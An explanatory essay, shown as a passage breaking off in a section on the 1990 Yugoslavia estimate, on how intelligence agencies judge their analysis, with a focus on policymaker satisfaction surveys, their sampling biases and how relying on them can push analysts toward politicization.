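# Policymaker satisfaction as a measure of intelligence analysis, and how it can lead to politicization

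## What is intelligence analysis for, and how can anyone tell whether it is good?

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats into judgments that help officials decide what to do. Most analysts work for government agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the United States, and write for policymakers. These include presidents and ministers, as well as the generals, diplomats and aides who use intelligence to make decisions or advise others. Agencies have no obvious test of whether their analysis is good, so they often ask policymakers how satisfied they are. Asking is easy, but it can give analysts a reason to write what policymakers want to hear.

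### From raw report to finished judgment

An intercepted phone call, a satellite photograph or a message from a spy is raw intelligence. It becomes finished intelligence when analysts have weighed it against everything else they know and interpreted it. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who briefed the vice president, describes an analyst's job in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) as explaining what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In the United States the most prominent product is the President's Daily Brief, a summary for the president and a few senior officials. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies give a more formal, coordinated judgment on a major question.

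An analyst's work often begins with a question too broad to answer. Robert Levine, who ran the CIA's program for evaluating its own published analysis, gives the example in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* of a policymaker who asks whether a foreign state is stable. The analyst has to find out whether the policymaker is worried about a coup, an economic collapse or a popular revolt, break that worry into questions that evidence can settle, and tell intelligence collectors what to look for. The analyst then writes a draft, which managers review, editors shorten, and other offices with a stake in the subject comment on. These steps catch mistakes, but they can also change the message. Levine complains that editing often removes historical background and comparisons with other countries, which policymakers have repeatedly told the CIA they value. The policymaker receives the finished document,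 sometimes along with a briefer who takes questions back to the analysts.

Analysts do not tell policymakers which policy to choose, a rule the U.S. Intelligence Community states in its public summary of its role. Policymakers, in turn, are free to dismiss what analysts conclude, as a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. A minister may accept every word of a report and still decide the other way because of cost, law or an ally's objections, so the decision alone cannot show whether the report was good.

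Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, sorts the methods agencies have tried for evaluating analysis into three groups, based on what they assess: whether a product met the standards of the craft, whether its judgments proved accurate, and whether it influenced a decision. Riehle, who spent three decades as a US counterintelligence analyst, finds all three informative but none of them sufficient.

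### Grading against the standards

The American standards grew out of two failures by US agencies, which did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then wrongly judged that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and made it responsible for the quality of analysis. ODNI issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, credit the directive with a modest improvement, mainly because it made the products of different agencies easier to compare. They also note that its ideas differ little from those Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, published in 1949.

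The later version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also lists nine tradecraft standards. A product should:

1. describe the quality of its sources;
2. explain its uncertainties;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternatives;
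5. address matters relevant to its readers;
6. argue clearly;
7. explain any change from earlier judgments;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The directive even assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, so "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

A group inside ODNI called Analytic Integrity and Standards grades the analysis. As Riehle describes the process, the group draws a random sample of products from across the agencies each year. Two graders separately score each product against the standards, from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent. They then agree on a common grade, which a third grader reviews. ODNI sends a summary to Congress. Individual agencies run similar programs. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the graders come from a different division than the product's author, so they may know little about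 the subject.

The graders normally skip standard 8, accuracy. This is understandable, since reading a report can show them whether it explains its sources but not whether a coup will happen next spring. The grades therefore measure workmanship, and a report that earns a 3 on every other standard can still be wrong.

Critics doubt that evaluations under the directive are reliable. Riehle cites research by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, who found that these evaluations can vary widely and that graders need training to calibrate their scores. He also cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder's warning that a tired grader may look only for surface signs of compliance. Outsiders have had trouble checking the ratings because the document that describes the scale did not appear to be public, according to van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019). *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an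 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that tradecraft could become a bureaucratic performance with little connection to the mission.

It is also unclear how much grading still goes on. ODNI had about 2,000 employees in early 2025. By July 2026 it had little more than half that, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Curlee and Feinberg report that the acting director, Bill Pulte, also fired the head of Mission Integration, the part of ODNI that the directive makes responsible for product reviews. In November his successor, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to return, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

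### Why accuracy is hard to score

Checking old forecasts against events can leave some of them unresolved. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee commissioned a review of its main studies of Communist intentions since January 1947. Riehle reports that the reviewers examined 36 assessments and found that events had borne out 25. Three, all about China, had turned out wrong, and the reviewers classed the other eight as "not yet proved incorrect."

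That is a success rate of 69 percent if all eight open cases eventually proved wrong, and 92 percent if they all proved right. Neither figure reflects the committee's worst failures, because a count of right and wrong statements leaves out warnings that were never written. The committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950.

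The reviewers also admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its judgments equivocally enough to leave itself a wide margin of error. If a report says that a government "could" fall, no later event can contradict it. Giving a probability is more honest, but a single forecast still can't be checked. The directive defines "likely" as a 55 to 80 percent chance, so events that analysts call likely should fail to happen 20 to 45 percent of the time. Only a large number of forecasts can show whether an analyst uses the word that way.

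Long-range forecasts cause a different problem, because the evaluator has to choose when to stop waiting. In March 1950 the committee considered when the Soviet Union would think itself ready to risk a major war. It judged that war was unlikely before 1952, but attached several conditions and gave no end date. Riehle remarks that this judgment could have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

Policymakers ask many questions whose answers may never be checked. Analysts can eventually check the range of a missile, but they may never learn what a foreign leader privately intended or whether he changed his mind at the last moment. Riehle borrows Gregory Treverton's terms for this distinction, calling questions with a definite, checkable answer "puzzles" and the rest "mysteries."

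Some warnings also prevent what they predict. Riehle recounts that when General Martin Herem took command of Estonia's defense forces in 2018, he reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. If intelligence officers warn of an invasion and the army mobilizes, the mobilization may deter the enemy, and critics will then call the warning a false alarm. They will also call it an intelligence failure if an invasion comes without warning.

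Analysis can still be scored. Mandel and Barnes, in a study that Riehle cites, had two outside experts code the outcomes of forecasts by a Canadian government assessment unit. The unit produced false positives 7 percent of the time and false negatives 5 percent of the time, a very good record, but only 80 percent of the forecasts were clear enough to score. The ODNI graders don't usually test accuracy, but they did so on request for a 2016 report on the Office of Naval Intelligence and had the same difficulty. About 56 percent of that office's judgments about the future proved accurate, compared with 87 percent for the agencies as a whole, and the graders found 45 percent of all judgments unclear.

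### Did it make a difference?

The remaining measure, whether a report influenced a decision, comes closest to the purpose of the work, and Riehle thinks it may be the hardest to apply. A report is one of many things on a policymaker's mind, and nobody can rerun the decision without it. Riehle once sent a report to a military or security reader and a few days later saw an operation that matched what he had written. The reader sent no feedback, and Riehle never learned whether the report had contributed to the operation.

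Written records provide limited evidence of whether analysis influenced policy. From 1955 into the 1960s, the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the estimates that had contributed to US national security policy. In one list, it credited an estimate from July 1958 with helping to shape a policy paper dated May 1958. Riehle suggests that the CIA must have briefed officials from a draft, which is plausible. But even if an entry on such a list shows that officials had an estimate available when they wrote a policy, it doesn't show that the policy would have been different without it.

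Good analysis can also fail to influence policy. In October 1990 a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would cease to exist within a year and that serious ethnic violence would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June, and the predicted violence followed. Riehle judges that the estimate would also have scored well on most of the later tradecraft standards, yet it had little effect on US decisions. Treverton and Renanah Miles, who studied the case in 2015, found that policymakers were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and that two senior officials already considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The estimate had also concluded that the United States could do little to hold the country together. It is hard to say how much the estimate's lack of influence should count against the analysts.

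### What a policymaker's opinion can mean

These measures will frustrate an agency head who has to show this year that the agency's analysis is worth the money. Tradecraft grades don't measure whether the analysis was right, accuracy may take years to settle, and influence is hard to observe because it mostly occurs in someone else's thinking. A policymaker's opinion is available within days, takes a few minutes to give, requires no knowledge of how events turned out, and comes from the person for whom the analyst did the work, which helps explain why agencies rely on it. According to Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, how much policymakers appreciate and use an intelligence service's products is a standard measure of success at every level of that service. ODNI's evaluation program includes hundreds of interviews a year with senior readers, and agencies also use surveys and feedback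 forms.

Asking whether the reader liked a report can stand in for several different questions. Suppose an official must decide whether to reopen an embassy, with a staff of 40, in a country where a ceasefire has just begun. She has argued for reopening for months. Analysts send her a report judging that the ceasefire is likely to collapse before summer, with an annex on safe roads and hospitals. She finds the main judgment unhelpfully gloomy, but the annex is just what her planners need. She reopens the embassy on schedule but sends 15 people instead of 40. The ceasefire holds, and the small staff cannot keep up with the work.

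| Measure | What it captures | Result for the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How pleased the policymaker says she is with the intelligence | Low: 2 out of 5 |
| Usefulness | Her statement that the product helped her in the job | High: 4 out of 5 |
| Influence | Whether it changed what she thought or did | Partial: she still reopened, with 25 fewer people |
| Decision value | How much better the decision turned out because of the intelligence | Negative: an understaffed embassy and no emergency |

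Decision value matters most to the public, but it is the hardest to measure because it depends on luck and on what she would have done without the report. Suppose that having 25 extra people in the country during a collapse would do 25 units of harm, counting money and danger, while being 25 people short in peacetime does 10 units of harm in lost work. If the chance of collapse was 60 percent, the smaller embassy was worth 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 10 = 11 units on average. It was a good bet, even though no collapse came and it lost 10. A form that she fills in the week after reading the report can record her satisfaction and how useful she thought the report was, but not this calculation.

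If the agency treats her 2 out of 5 as the report's grade, the analyst may well write next time that the ceasefire "could" collapse. That would be a small case of politicization, which means bending intelligence judgments, or their use, to serve a policy or political preference. The pressure can come from policymakers, managers or analysts themselves. Curlee cites the scholar Richard Betts's observation that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they simply disagree.

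## How do agencies find out whether policymakers are satisfied?

In the embassy example, the official scored her report on a form. A real policymaker might well ignore such a form, so American agencies have tried other ways to learn what policymakers think. They have run large surveys, asked briefers to report what they hear, interviewed senior officials once a year and counted how many people opened a document. These methods reach different people and measure different things, so a high score means little unless the reader knows who answered and what they were asked.

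### The surveys of 1980 and 1988

The Intelligence Producers' Council, a US interagency body, twice asked senior officials what they thought of the intelligence they received. In 1980 it surveyed 133 people who had served under President Carter, and in 1988 it surveyed 234 officials of the Reagan administration. The 1988 respondents held the rank of deputy assistant secretary or higher and included former secretary of defense Caspar Weinberger and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, compares the results of the two surveys.

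In 1988 the council asked officials how satisfied they were with three kinds of intelligence. The first kept them informed about world affairs, the second about their own areas of responsibility, and the third addressed "policy objectives of the current administration." According to the article, the last phrase could have been clearer, but other answers suggest that it at least partly captured how well intelligence supported decisions.

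| Kind of intelligence, 1988 | Very satisfied | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Very dissatisfied | Called it essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World affairs | 24% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Official's own area | 28% | 61% | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Support for decisions | 9% | 64% | 21% | 6% | 15% |

Adding the first two columns gives satisfaction rates of 93 percent for world affairs, 89 percent for the official's own area and 73 percent for decision support. Officials were most satisfied with background on world affairs, which only 8 percent considered essential, and least satisfied with the intelligence closest to their decisions. An agency head could still present all three rates to Congress as good news. The combined rates also understate the difference, because the share who were "satisfied" hardly varies among the three kinds of intelligence, while the share who were "very satisfied" falls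 from about a quarter to 9 percent.

The Carter officials had made much the same complaint. More than 40 percent of them said they received too little analysis prepared specifically for policy options or operational planning, and over half rated the quality of what they did receive "fair" or "poor."

In 1988, 38 percent of respondents at the State Department were dissatisfied with decision support, compared with 30 percent at Defense, 17 percent at the White House and 7 percent at the mostly economic agencies. Some of these groups were small. The White House figure represents about three of the 19 officials who took part.

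The mix of departments also changed between the surveys, which can shift the overall score even if nobody's opinion changes. Defense officials made up 32 percent of the sample in 1980 and 48 percent in 1988, while the share from economic agencies fell from 28 to 15 percent. With the 1980 mix, the overall dissatisfaction rate for decision support in 1988 would have been about 24 percent instead of 27. An agency that tracks its score from year to year could easily mistake even this small difference for a change in quality.

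### What "satisfied" concealed

*Surveying Intelligence Consumers* suggests that many of the 73 percent may have been giving "at best a soft endorsement." Other answers in the survey support this. About 30 percent of all respondents, and over half of those at the White House, said they had sometimes asked for intelligence and received it too late or not at all. Fewer than half of all respondents always sought intelligence before acting, although nearly all believed it might have helped. Around 40 percent blamed a lack of time, and another 20 percent had assumed that the intelligence would be unavailable or useless.

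The survey ended with an open question about how to improve the usefulness and quality of intelligence support. Nearly half of the officials asked for work better suited to their needs, quicker answers, easier ways to make requests or more personal contact. Only about 15 percent thought the substance or quality of the intelligence needed to improve, and 5 percent wrote that they were satisfied.

These write-in answers are probably more informative than the ratings. A busy official can tick "satisfied" out of courtesy, or because the service is no worse than expected, but writing an answer takes some thought. The written answers also gave the agencies something to act on, unlike a score of 73 percent.

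The article recommended that agencies act on the survey results. It argued that analysts should spend close to a third of their time keeping up with the policy process and shift effort from scheduled research to the questions officials were asking. The author acknowledged that this would make it harder for analysts to avoid being drawn into policymaking, and that policymakers' opinions of their work would count for more in their careers, but considered these risks worth taking. A survey that began as a way to learn what officials wanted could therefore change what analysts were rewarded for.

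### As useful as the newspaper

Both surveys also asked officials how useful they found five kinds of information. Current intelligence covers the latest events, in-depth intelligence consists of longer analytical studies, and basic intelligence supplies facts, such as a foreign leader's biography or the size of an army. The other two were raw reports, such as diplomatic cables, and sources outside intelligence, such as newspapers and academic research.

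| Kind of information | Useful, 1980 | Useful, 1988 | Spent at least an hour a week on it, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intelligence | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| In-depth intelligence | 72% | 74% | 39% |
| Non-intelligence sources | 71% | 73% | 63% |
| Basic intelligence | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| Raw reports | 66% | 66% | 50% |

In 1988, officials found newspapers and other outside sources about as useful as finished intelligence, and far more of them spent an hour a week on these sources than on in-depth studies. The author sensibly explains that officials also need to know what Congress, the public and their rivals in other departments are paying attention to, which they can't learn from a classified study of a foreign army. The author also suspects that policymakers like newspapers because the writing is conversational and full of personalities, while finished intelligence is dense and abstract.

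The result is less damning than it looks, because the council did not ask officials to choose between sources or to say how much they would lose without each one. An official can find both a newspaper and an intelligence report useful and still be much worse off without the report, because anyone can buy the newspaper, including the foreign government that the report describes.

The two columns are hard to compare because the council changed the possible answers. In 1980 officials could choose "very useful," "fairly useful," "not particularly useful" or "of no use." In 1988 the choices were "essential," "very useful," "somewhat useful" and "not useful," so three were positive and only one was negative. To compare the surveys, the author counted half of the "somewhat useful" answers as "useful" and the other half as "not very useful."

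The way "somewhat useful" answers were counted could have changed the apparent trend. With those answers split evenly between the two categories, 78 percent of the 1988 officials counted as finding current intelligence useful and 12 percent as finding it not very useful. The 12 percent includes half of the "somewhat useful" answers, so at most 24 percent of officials gave that answer. In that extreme case, counting all of those answers as favorable would have given 90 percent, and counting none of them would have given 66 percent. The 1980 figure was 84 percent, so the same 1988 answers could have shown a rise of six points or a fall of 18, instead of a fall of six.

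Because the samples were small, the author treated any difference of less than 10 points as negligible, including the six-point one. The author also reports that each survey leads to the same findings when analyzed on its original scale. The halving matters only for comparisons over time, but an agency needs those comparisons to know whether it is improving.

### Forms, clicks and requests

Large surveys are rare, so agencies also attach feedback forms to individual reports. The forms typically ask whether the report was useful and timely, whether it met the reader's needs, and whether the reader used it in a decision. According to Riehle, only a few readers fill them in, and those who do tend to be either very pleased or very displeased. An average score can hide this split. If ten readers give a report 5 out of 5 and another ten give it 1, the average is 3, the same as if all twenty had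 given it a 3.

Comments can be just as uninformative as scores. Brian Holmes, a dean at the National Intelligence University, writes in *Feedback Driven Decisions and the Evolution of Intelligence Analysis* (The Strategy Bridge) that "Read with interest" is a common response. An analyst who receives this comment doesn't know whether the report answered the right question. Holmes also points out that a report written for the National Security Council may reach an assistant secretary of defense several days later. The council may find the report timely while the assistant secretary finds it useless, and both could be right.

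The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis writes for many readers outside the federal government, including state and local police. A 2007 law requires the department to let state, local and tribal readers comment on the quality and usefulness of its intelligence, and to report each year to two committees of Congress on what those readers said and how it adjusted its work. The office therefore attaches a voluntary questionnaire to its finished reports, with five-point scales for usefulness, timeliness and other qualities.

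*Homeland Security* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, describes how the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office neglected its readers' feedback. The office sent its annual reports to Congress from 2010 to 2017, then stopped. Its officials told GAO that nobody had assigned them the task. The office passed readers' ratings on to the units that wrote the intelligence reports, but never assessed whether the ratings helped those units understand their readers. GAO doubted that the feedback fully reflected readers' interests and concerns.

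The office resumed its reports to Congress in March 2024, added a question about readers' information needs to its forms, and hired staff for a new Feedback Branch. In June 2025, eighteen years after Congress passed the law, it told GAO that it was still looking for ways to improve the "volume and quality" of the feedback.

The office also had 13 performance measures, but GAO found that they clearly matched only three of the office's 16 strategic goals. Officials said they had designed the measures around producing finished intelligence. One measure tracked the percentage of finished reports that the office shared with state, local, tribal, territorial and private-sector partners, but not whether the partners read them.

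Computers can at least record whether someone read a document. FCW (2016), a trade magazine on government technology, reported that the department could track how often other analysts clicked through to a document, how long readers spent on it and how often they forwarded it. This tracking doesn't depend on readers filling in forms, but it measures attention rather than satisfaction. A reader may spend ten minutes on a page because it is fascinating or because the main point is hard to find, and a click from another analyst gives no information about a policymaker.

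Some managers treat new requests as a sign of satisfaction. Holmes led a branch at the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2010 to 2012 that counted formal requests for analysis, and he saw the number rise at a pace he found alarming. Most people, he writes in The Strategy Bridge, would expect dissatisfied readers to ask for less. That expectation is reasonable for readers who can get analysis elsewhere, but some of them could not. Holmes mentions that the law required officials who bought new weapons to include intelligence on threats in their justifications. These officials would have kept asking whatever they thought of the answers. A policymaker may also send a second request because the first report missed the point.

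### Asking face to face

A briefer can notice reactions that a feedback form would miss. If a president interrupts the second paragraph of the President's Daily Brief to ask about a rival general, the briefer can tell the analysts that the first paragraph should have covered that general. The brief is so secret that few people hear these reactions directly, and everyone else has to rely on the briefer's account.

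One important reader's reaction can also influence many agencies. Holmes recalls that President Obama began receiving his intelligence on a tablet in 2012, and that his response affected how agencies across the intelligence community presented information. Other policymakers may have liked the change too, but the agencies were responding to Obama's preferences.

*Surveying Intelligence Consumers* reported that 37 percent of officials in the 1988 survey liked oral briefings very much, compared with 28 percent for formal publications and 27 percent for papers written specially for them. Yet 95 CIA branch chiefs and experienced analysts estimated that their branches devoted only about 10 percent of their production effort to briefings and 30 percent to hardcover studies. More than 80 percent of the briefings answered a request, compared with about 20 percent of the hardcover studies. The paper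 suggested moving some effort toward briefings, but warned that they would lose their value without basic research behind them. Policymakers may not notice that research, so a satisfaction survey is likely to understate its value.

The Defense Intelligence Agency uses a more systematic version of the briefer's method. Its defense intelligence officers, who link the agency to senior Pentagon and White House officials, interview policymakers every year about how useful the intelligence was. Riehle reports that policymakers can sometimes name a report that helped with a decision, but more often they speak in general terms because no single report stands out. A separate office at the agency tracks whether defense leaders read the analysis, ask follow-up questions or criticize it.

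An interviewer can ask what a policymaker means by "useful" and press for an example, which isn't possible with a form. But the interviewer comes from the agency under review, and the policymaker will often have to work with that person again, so it is easy to say that the intelligence has been very helpful. Policymakers do complain when they are unhappy enough, and Riehle thinks that analysts hear about failures more often than successes. Interviewers are most likely to misread officials who are mildly disappointed, too polite to complain but not impressed enough to praise.

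### The search for a regular measure

In 1993 President Clinton ordered the National Performance Review, which examined how well the federal government was working. It concluded that the intelligence community and its readers needed to redefine their relationship. The recommendation, published in *The Intelligence Community*, states that the agencies had no systematic way to measure how well they met readers' needs.

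The review's 1993 plan proposed an ombudsman who would develop measures of "customer satisfaction," stay in constant contact with readers and settle disputes over the support they received. This official would be an advocate for readers, unlike an analytic ombudsman, who hears complaints of bias or politicization. The plan suggested that the post would become unnecessary once the agencies had achieved "real or perceived satisfaction." Perceived satisfaction may be enough for an agency that wants to please its readers, but it does not ensure that the country gets the accurate warnings it needs.

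The review also recommended a process to track readers' needs continuously. It is unclear whether agencies carried out the recommendations. Congress asked GAO to monitor this, but according to Riehle, the Director of Central Intelligence refused to supply the documents. The CIA maintained that only certain congressional committees had the right to oversee intelligence. Riehle adds that the government has never publicly revealed whether intelligence became more useful to policymakers as a result of the recommendations.

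ODNI's Office of Analytic Integrity and Standards, which grades tradecraft, now also surveys readers in policymaking agencies each year about the objectivity, timeliness, accuracy, usefulness and sourcing of analysis. In 2015 the ratings were generally positive, though those for sourcing varied more. Only 15 percent of respondents that year said they had seen the Office of Naval Intelligence's products.

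That 15 percent matters more than the scores those readers gave. If all of them had been satisfied, the naval office would have had a perfect satisfaction rate, even though 85 percent of the policymakers surveyed had no opinion of its work. The low figure does not necessarily mean the office failed, since an official who deals with bank sanctions may have no use for a report on submarines. To judge the figure, ODNI would need to know how many of the 85 percent had to make a decision that the naval office could have helped with.

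Outsiders have run surveys as well. Kurata and Ylber describe one that their organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, sent to 299 current and former national security officials in March 2023. Of the 86 who took part, nearly three quarters had used intelligence daily. The researchers describe satisfaction as exceptionally high, and 57 percent of respondents said intelligence influenced their policy decisions frequently or every time. Yet about 73 percent said they had frequently or always wanted better intelligence for those decisions. These answers are compatible, because officials can value intelligence and depend on it while still wanting it to be much better.

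In the later survey, analysis directly related to policy options was one of the two areas where officials saw the most room for improvement. For everyday information, they used news media more than the intelligence community, by 29 to 23 percent. The 1989 article reported similar gaps. Because different organizations conducted the two surveys 35 years apart, it is less likely that either result was caused by how the questions were worded.

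### Who is missing from the score

The official who gives a rating may not have read what the analysts wrote. In 1980 more than 80 percent of respondents said that their staffs screened some or all of their intelligence. In 1988 nearly 65 percent said that their staffs summarized or edited it, a drop that *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* attributes to a narrower question. The most common reason for editing was to shorten the text, which 66 percent mentioned, followed by removing irrelevant material. Half of the officials said that their staffs edited intelligence "to identify or emphasize support for current policy concerns." This could mean harmless highlighting, but it could also mean that an aide moves the welcome paragraph to the top and cuts the doubts below it. The official would then be rating a message that the analysts had not written.

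Policymakers also increasingly sent their requests through staff. Between the two surveys, the share of officials who took requests directly to an intelligence officer daily or weekly fell from 44 to 21 percent, while the share who used their own staff rose from 55 to 65 percent. The 1993 review recognized the importance of these aides and proposed a one-week course to teach newly appointed executive assistants about intelligence and the value of feedback.

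Other policymakers are missing because they never reply. Suppose an agency sends a weekly report to 200 policymakers, of whom 100 are satisfied and 100 are not. A true satisfaction rate would be 50 percent. Now suppose that 30 percent of the satisfied readers return the form, perhaps because they know the analysts and wish them well, but only 10 percent of the dissatisfied readers bother. The agency receives 30 favorable forms and 10 unfavorable ones, and its score is

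30 / (30 + 10) = 75 percent.

Reminders may not solve the problem. If they double the response rate in both groups, the agency will receive 60 favorable forms and 20 unfavorable ones. The score will still be 75 percent, and the agency will be more confident in that wrong number. If dissatisfied readers are the ones more eager to reply, the score will be too low instead. With the two original response rates reversed, the agency would receive 10 favorable forms and 30 unfavorable ones, for a score of 25 percent. Without reminders, 40 of the 200 readers reply in either case, so the agency can't tell from the response rate alone whether its score is too high or too low.

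In the 2023 survey, about 62 people, or 73 percent of those who replied, wanted better intelligence. If none of the officials who didn't reply felt the same way, the true share among all 299 would be 21 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 92 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies don't rule them out. Kurata and Ylber warn of this nonresponse bias and add that they surveyed only people whom their organization's staff already knew.

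The same calculation is impossible for 1988 because the published account gives the number of officials who answered but not the number asked. Two of the reasons the account gives for trusting the results are that they match what intelligence officers had heard from policymakers and that the two surveys agree. Neither reason is strong. The policymakers who talk to intelligence officers are probably also the ones who answer their surveys, and if the same kind of person declined to reply in both years, both surveys would be wrong in the same way.

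Over time, this bias can raise an agency's satisfaction score as it loses dissatisfied readers. In the invented example, suppose half of the dissatisfied policymakers stop reading the weekly report and no longer receive the form. The next year, the agency gets the same 30 favorable replies but only five unfavorable ones, and its score rises from 75 to 86 percent.

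## What is the case for letting policymakers judge intelligence?

Agencies shouldn't ignore what policymakers think of their work just because satisfaction surveys can be badly biased. Some of the people who argued hardest for listening to policymakers were intelligence officers. Jack Davis, who had served in the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, the branch that writes its analysis, argued in *Defining The Analytic Mission* (1995) that even a perfectly objective assessment serves the country badly if key officials think it adds little to their work. He also argued that officials' approval could not make up for weak evidence and reasoning.

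### Analysis that nobody uses

Intelligence analysis can do good only through people with the power to act, such as by ordering an evacuation or signing a treaty, which is why Davis calls policymaking "the only national security game in town." Former officials readily told interviewers that they had skipped some CIA products because they saw no loss in not knowing what was in them. Even if a skipped report was completely accurate, it could have helped no one. Davis also worried that Congress, which sets the CIA's budget, might not keep paying for analysis that policymakers don't value.

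After the Cold War, several panels reached similar conclusions. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reviews five of their reports. In 1996 a task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, found that the military made good use of analysis, but that policymakers outside the Defense Department too often considered it unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant and were turning to the media, think tanks and their own staffs. The task force wanted less separation between intelligence and policy, and admired the British system, in which policy officials help write and approve assessments. A second task force, at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed requiring analysts to work in a policy office before they could reach the senior ranks. Its director, Richard Haass, later told senior CIA analysts that they "must not produce literature" but results.

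The panels knew that closer contact could distort analysis. The Council's task force wanted intelligence chiefs to defend their analysts' independence and wanted competing assessments of controversial questions. The Brown Commission, which Congress created to review the intelligence agencies, considered the danger real but manageable, because several experts review almost every product and not all of them know what a particular reader wants to hear. Both groups thought irrelevant analysis was probably the bigger problem. Davis had told the commission that an analyst who faced no risk of politicization probably wasn't doing the job.

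The panels were less independent of one another than their agreement suggests. Richard Kerr, a former head of CIA analysis, and Morton Abramowitz, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, sat on both task forces. Davis testified to the Brown Commission and belonged to another of the five panels. Policymakers' complaints are also a poor guide to which danger is greater. A policymaker will complain about a report that didn't help, but has no reason to complain about one an analyst slanted to please him. Panels that listen to policymakers will therefore hear more about irrelevance than about politicization.

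### What policymakers know that analysts don't

A policymaker knows which decisions are coming up and which facts might change them. Davis describes an official who had been spending more than 60 hours a week on an important negotiation when the CIA sent him an article recounting the week's events. The official felt insulted. "I am the story," he said, and asked analysts to tell him something he didn't already know. A tradecraft grader would probably have missed this problem, because the article could still have been accurate, clear and well sourced.

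Many senior officials are also experts. Davis writes that assistant secretaries and directors on the National Security Council staff see themselves as "the analysts of last resort," because they tell the president what is happening in a country and what will probably happen next. They want evidence and arguments that help them reach their own conclusions, and many prefer briefings because they can cross-examine the analyst.

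Policymakers' questions can expose weak evidence. Davis admits that he and other veteran analysts sometimes trusted highly classified information that turned out to be third-hand speculation or an attempt at deception. In 1998, a commission on missile threats chaired by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that senior policymakers had a duty to ask probing questions and make sure analysts had considered alternatives.

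Davis thinks policymakers have good reason to want honest answers, because a false premise won't make a policy work even if it helps win an argument in Washington. One former senior official told him that policymakers are like surgeons, who don't last long if they ignore what they see when they cut. The comparison is a little generous to policymakers, since a surgeon usually learns the result quickly, while an official may have left the government before a policy fails.

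Policymakers can also be right when they suspect analysts of bias. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) describes a dispute over Sihanoukville, a Cambodian port. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economic analysts argued that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port to its forces in South Vietnam. They kept to this view as contrary evidence accumulated. In July 1970, President Nixon told his intelligence advisory board that the CIA might have played down the port deliberately. A CIA historian later interviewed surviving participants and found some truth in the charge. Some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse.

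Proof of the shipments, not Nixon's suspicion, led the analysts to correct their mistake in mid-1970. The Americans got that proof from the Cambodian officers who had overthrown Sihanouk. Policymakers also had their own preferences. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled that officials who favored attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia stressed the port's importance, while opponents played it down. A complaint like Nixon's gives an agency good reason to recheck its evidence, but not to adopt the president's view.

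### A third of the working week

Analysts can't rely on policymakers to explain what they need. Even Sherman Kent, who preferred to keep some distance from policymakers, complained in the 1940s that they failed to tell analysts about their changing plans. By 1989 *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* had concluded that analysts would have to find out for themselves, so it proposed that they spend about 15 hours of a 45-hour week following the policy process. They would study how Washington makes foreign policy, follow the legislation and budgets that set its timetable, and learn about their readers' interests and personalities. They would also talk with policy officials and attend congressional hearings.

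The article acknowledged that analysts would put less effort into learning about foreign countries, although it said they should still spend most of their time on the knowledge that made their work credible. It also listed the risks that the change would draw analysts into policymaking, give readers' opinions more weight in analysts' careers, reduce analysts' freedom to choose their own work, and leave managers with less knowledge of what analysts produced and less control over it.

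The author accepted these risks for two reasons. American power was declining relative to other countries', so the government could no longer withstand repeated mistakes. And only the intelligence agencies had both the mission and the ability to meet all of a policymaker's information needs. These are good reasons to give policymakers more help, but they don't address the worry that policymakers can affect analysts' careers. If the government can withstand fewer mistakes, it has even more need of analysts who will give bad news to policymakers who influence their promotions.

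### The warning about Yugoslavia

The October 1990 estimate that forecast Yugoslavia's breakup had almost no effect on US policy, so it is a useful test of the argument for closer ties. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) draws on interviews with people who worked on the estimate and people who received it.

No policymaker had asked for the intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia. Marten van Heuven, the national intelligence officer for Europe, commissioned it in the spring of 1990, after participants at a conference he had organized warned of chaos and civil war. The first draft predicted that Yugoslavia would muddle through because its people, especially its army officers, would not let the country collapse. Van Heuven, who had visited Belgrade, found this unpersuasive and gave the job to another drafter. The new version forecast a violent breakup, and the participating agencies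 accepted it without a dissenting footnote.

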